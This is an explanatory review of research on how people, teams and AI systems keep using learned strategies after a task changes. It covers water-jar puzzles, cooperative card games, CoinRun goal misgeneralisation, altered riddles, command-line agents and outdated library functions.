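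Shulman had also tested rats on a task where the old method was clearly more work. Ten rats learned a short path to food, and then a harness forced them along a zigzag path about fifty times. After Shulman removed the harness, the rats often kept taking the zigzag path, even though they had learned the short one first.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009) by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems.

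| Practice problems | Used the short cut on both of the first two problems that had one | Solved the problem that the long method cannot solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem stopped most students from using the short cut, but many failed the last kind of problem only after 20 or more practice problems. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because students with 40 practice problems solved 98% of them and were the quickest on the final one. The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall result fits the prediction that lag deepens with the length of past success.

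### A routine that two players share

A firm's routines also depend on what other people expect. For their 1994 paper, *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan designed a card game to study such routines. Two players each hold one card and take turns swapping it with a card on the table. They are not allowed to talk. They finish a hand by getting the 2 of hearts into the target position. One player may swap with the card in that position only if the colours match, and the other only if the numbers match. Every move costs the pair money.

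If the 4 of clubs starts in the target, a pair has two good ways to finish:

- The colour player puts in the 2 of clubs, and the number player replaces it with the 2 of hearts.
- The number player puts in the 4 of hearts, and the colour player replaces it with the 2 of hearts.

In the card game Cohen and Bacdayan studied, the quicker way to play depends on where the cards lie. Pairs of players became faster and more reliable as they repeated the same sequences of moves, but they sometimes reused a sequence in a hand it did not suit. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that players store such routines in procedural memory, which is also used for skills like typing.

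In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* (1997), Egidi and Narduzzo trained two groups of pairs of players on a card game. For 15 hands, one group received cards that favoured one way of finishing, while the other received cards that favoured the alternative. Both groups then played the same 27 randomly dealt hands. Of about 60 pairs, 27 kept almost entirely to the way they had learned first, even on hands where it took more moves. Both groups now had the same cards and rewards, so the difference between them must have come from their training.

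This is clear evidence of lag, but the lag had very little effect on performance. Both groups needed about 165 moves on average for the 27 hands. The eleven pairs that learned to coordinate using both ways took about 6.2 moves per hand, compared with 6.0 or 6.1 for the pairs that stuck to one. A player who switches can confuse a partner, who has to guess the plan from the cards. In another eight pairs, only one player discovered the alternative, and the two coordinated badly. Sticking to a shared routine can therefore be a reasonable choice even when a better one exists for the hand in play.

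### Agents that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent could still avoid enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent but pursues something other than the goal its developers intended. They distinguish it from failures of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

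An agent that always runs right will collect many coins by accident, so its score alone greatly understates its failure to seek the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels after it was moved. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

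"Old goal" may be a slightly misleading name for what went wrong. According to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never had the right goal, and moving the coin only revealed that. Polaroid's managers, by contrast, pursued a goal that had once been sound.

More varied training largely removes the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent could then reach coins anywhere. This supports the earlier suggestion that the variety of training matters as well as the amount.

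An AI system can also fail after a task changes because it has lost some of its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare and colleagues trained neural networks on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. The networks became worse at learning new tasks, sometimes severely, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike the CoinRun agent, these networks were trained on each new task, so a lack of information cannot explain their failure. Some existing methods eased the problem substantially, including Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks a network's weights and adds a little random noise to them.

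Loss of plasticity builds up over many changes, whereas Polaroid's difficulty followed decades of success with one product. Dohare and colleagues also describe earlier work on "primacy bias", a closer parallel to Polaroid's case, in which what a system learns early in reinforcement learning makes it worse at learning later. Neither problem affects a language model while its weights are frozen, but both could matter if developers kept retraining the same model for years.

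### Familiar puzzles with new answers

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the answer is simply that three days have passed. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to 100 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

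| | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least. 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles were trick answers where a plain one would do.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This fits the prediction that long success increases lag, but it is only a correlation. Researchers would have to vary how often a riddle appeared in training to show that repetition caused the errors.

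The altered question contained everything needed for the plain answer, and most people found it. Still, Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a trick in something worded like a riddle is usually a good policy. A bigger limitation is that the models answered without an extended reasoning mode and had to explain their answers in one sentence. The results may therefore show how models answer quickly rather than what they can do with more time.

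*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares hidden and obvious novelty more directly. It made small changes in wording that turned famous puzzles into easy ones, then moved the easy versions to unfamiliar settings. Every model did better when the setting was unfamiliar, although the task was no easier. Even reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave the original puzzle's solution to about a fifth of the easy versions that kept the familiar wording. This is good evidence for the prediction that a change does more harm when the new task looks familiar, at least when the model can already solve the new problem.

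Models can also carry over an old explanation. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 alterations to 25 logic puzzles and tested eleven models. The models were almost perfect on the original puzzles but did worse than people on the altered ones, where they confidently gave remembered solutions or reasons that no longer applied. Kasper's engineers did something similar when they blamed their customers' processing, although they were explaining away evidence of a mistake rather than explaining a puzzle wrongly.

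### Rules that change during the task

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes several times. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave language models 102 cards described in text and told them in advance that the rule would change. People make far fewer errors based on the old rule once they have worked out the new one, but the models' old-rule errors did not decline with longer exposure to the new rule. The models were also much less accurate than people.

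*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports the opposite result for models that can process images. The two studies used different models and may have presented the cards differently, so their results do not support a general claim that language models are inflexible.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, separates two ways a rule can change. For example, an agent might grow plants in a simulated greenhouse where more water at first means more growth. In a replacement, water stops mattering and light begins to matter. In a reversal, water still matters, but more of it now means less growth. Agents identified the replacements but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the replacements in 4.1%.

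A reversal is like the change in Kasper's aligner, where a familiar part had to work in a new way. The result therefore supports the prediction about familiar-looking changes, but reversals may simply be harder to identify, because an agent has to work out an effect's direction both before and after the change.

### Commands and software that stop working

Language models increasingly work as agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took tasks that an agent had solved and changed one thing its solution relied on. For example, a folder that the agent used for saving files might no longer accept new ones. The goal and instructions stayed the same, and the agent had to discover the change for itself. The table shows the results for three of the seven models on two sets of tasks, and the average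 for all seven.

| Share of tasks solved | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Average of seven models | 84.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well on the original tasks. After the change, GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2, while Kimi-2.6 lost 12.4. Skill at a task therefore appears to be a poor guide to how well a model copes when the task changes.

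Some of the loss is not lag, because a locked folder adds a step even for an agent with no old habits. The comparison also probably favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues used that model to create the changes and kept only those it could solve at least once.

Records of the agents' actions show that they often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Agents that adapted well used the evidence to diagnose the problem and make a new plan, while weaker ones more often repeated an approach that had failed and then gave up early.

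Software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, also change. A new version may rename a function or change what it requires. Language models may keep recommending outdated functions because they learn from code written for many versions, according to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026).

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested what happens when the prompt contradicts this training. They collected 270 changes that came too late to be in the models' training data and described each one in the prompt. The eleven models, all older, such as GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, at least partly adopted the change in 74.64% of attempts. Only 42.55% of the programs that adopted it ran, so roughly a third of all attempts produced working code that used the change.

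Most of these failures had causes other than lag. Only 16.4% of failures to adopt a change came from using the old function, while 42.1% came from leaving the required function out. Ninety-seven of the 270 changes introduced entirely new functions, so there was no old habit to overcome. Many of these models were probably just not very good at writing code from a description.

### What warnings, reasoning and retraining achieve

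A general warning can help people. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind" during the water-jar problems, over half used the simplest solution on the remaining ones. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested similar help for language models on altered school problems. Some models were shown the original problem for comparison, and some were given solved examples of altered problems. Both helped, but accuracy stayed more than 30 percentage points lower than on the original problems.

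Singh and colleagues measured the effect of telling an agent what had changed, without saying what to do about it. They divided the improvement by the original loss:

**share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ (success on the original task − success when not told)**

Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks and 70% of the changed ones, but 84% of the changed ones when told about the change. Telling it recovers 14 of the 20 points lost, or 70%. Singh and colleagues report that telling the agents recovered a substantial share of the loss across models. Much of the loss therefore came from difficulty finding and understanding the change. The rest could come from old habits or from the extra difficulty of the changed task, and this measure cannot separate the two.

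A warning also has to contain information the model can use. In *LibEvoBench* (2026), describing the function a program needed raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points in every model, but adding the library's version number did not raise it further. The models changed their answers in response to the number but lacked the knowledge to change them correctly. This problem is missing knowledge rather than lag, and it may be smaller in newer models, since GPT-5.5 showed the smallest gap between functions that had stayed the same and functions that had changed.

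In Ashik and colleagues' study, giving models full documentation raised the share of programs that ran from 42.55% to 66.36%. Asking a model to reason first or check its own work raised that share by about 11 percentage points, with checking contributing more, but barely affected how often models adopted a change. Singh and colleagues also found that extra reasoning often helped newer models, but not all of them. More effort can lead a model away from an old method, contrary to the prediction based on the newspapers. The weaker agents that kept repeating failed approaches fit that prediction better.

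Retraining works best when it includes the kinds of change the agents will face. In Singh and colleagues' study, ordinary training on command-line tasks improved the agents' performance but left a significant gap between original and changed tasks. The agents handled unseen changes better when training included changed versions of familiar tasks, and also when it taught them to state the purpose of each step, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Both gains carried over to another set of tasks. Rewarding the agents for stating suitable purposes changed their behaviour but did little more to help them adapt.

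*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) shows that a remedy for old habits can preserve them. It measured how much different systems' success depended on outdated functions. When such functions no longer counted as correct, scores fell by 4.88 percentage points for a retrained model, 3.66 for a model supplied with documentation, and 29.27 for a system with an added memory. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the study covered both writing new code and updating old code, but they fit the earlier concern that stored lessons can become routines.

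### Verdicts on the six predictions

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence that counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that look familiar do the most harm | Supported | Easy puzzles in familiar and unfamiliar settings |
| Models attribute their errors to familiar causes | Not directly tested | Agents that saw signs of a change but misdiagnosed it |
| More effort produces more of the old behaviour | Mixed | Weaker agents repeated themselves, but reasoning and checking often helped |
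| Models state a change correctly but act as before | Not directly tested | Code that ignored changes described in the prompt |
| Longer success deepens lag | Supported in people, suggestive for models | Practice with water jars; memorised riddles |
| Lag survives new information and incentives | Partly supported for information, untested for incentives | Losses that remained after agents learned of a change |

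Singh and colleagues came close to testing whether models attribute errors to familiar causes, because they knew exactly what they had changed. But a model can fail to find the right cause without settling on a familiar one.

Ashik and colleagues' results don't show whether models act as before even when they can correctly state what changed. The prompt described the change, but a model that ignored the description may never have understood it. Asking each model to explain the change before writing any code would show whether it did.

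None of these experiments changed a language model's incentives while keeping its information the same, so they cannot show whether incentives end a delay. The card game comes closest among the experiments on people because every unnecessary move cost money, but the amount never changed.

The language-model studies also don't compare their models with otherwise identical ones that never saw the old version of the task. Removing famous riddles from the training data of a large commercial model would be expensive, but researchers could train small models from scratch with and without those riddles.
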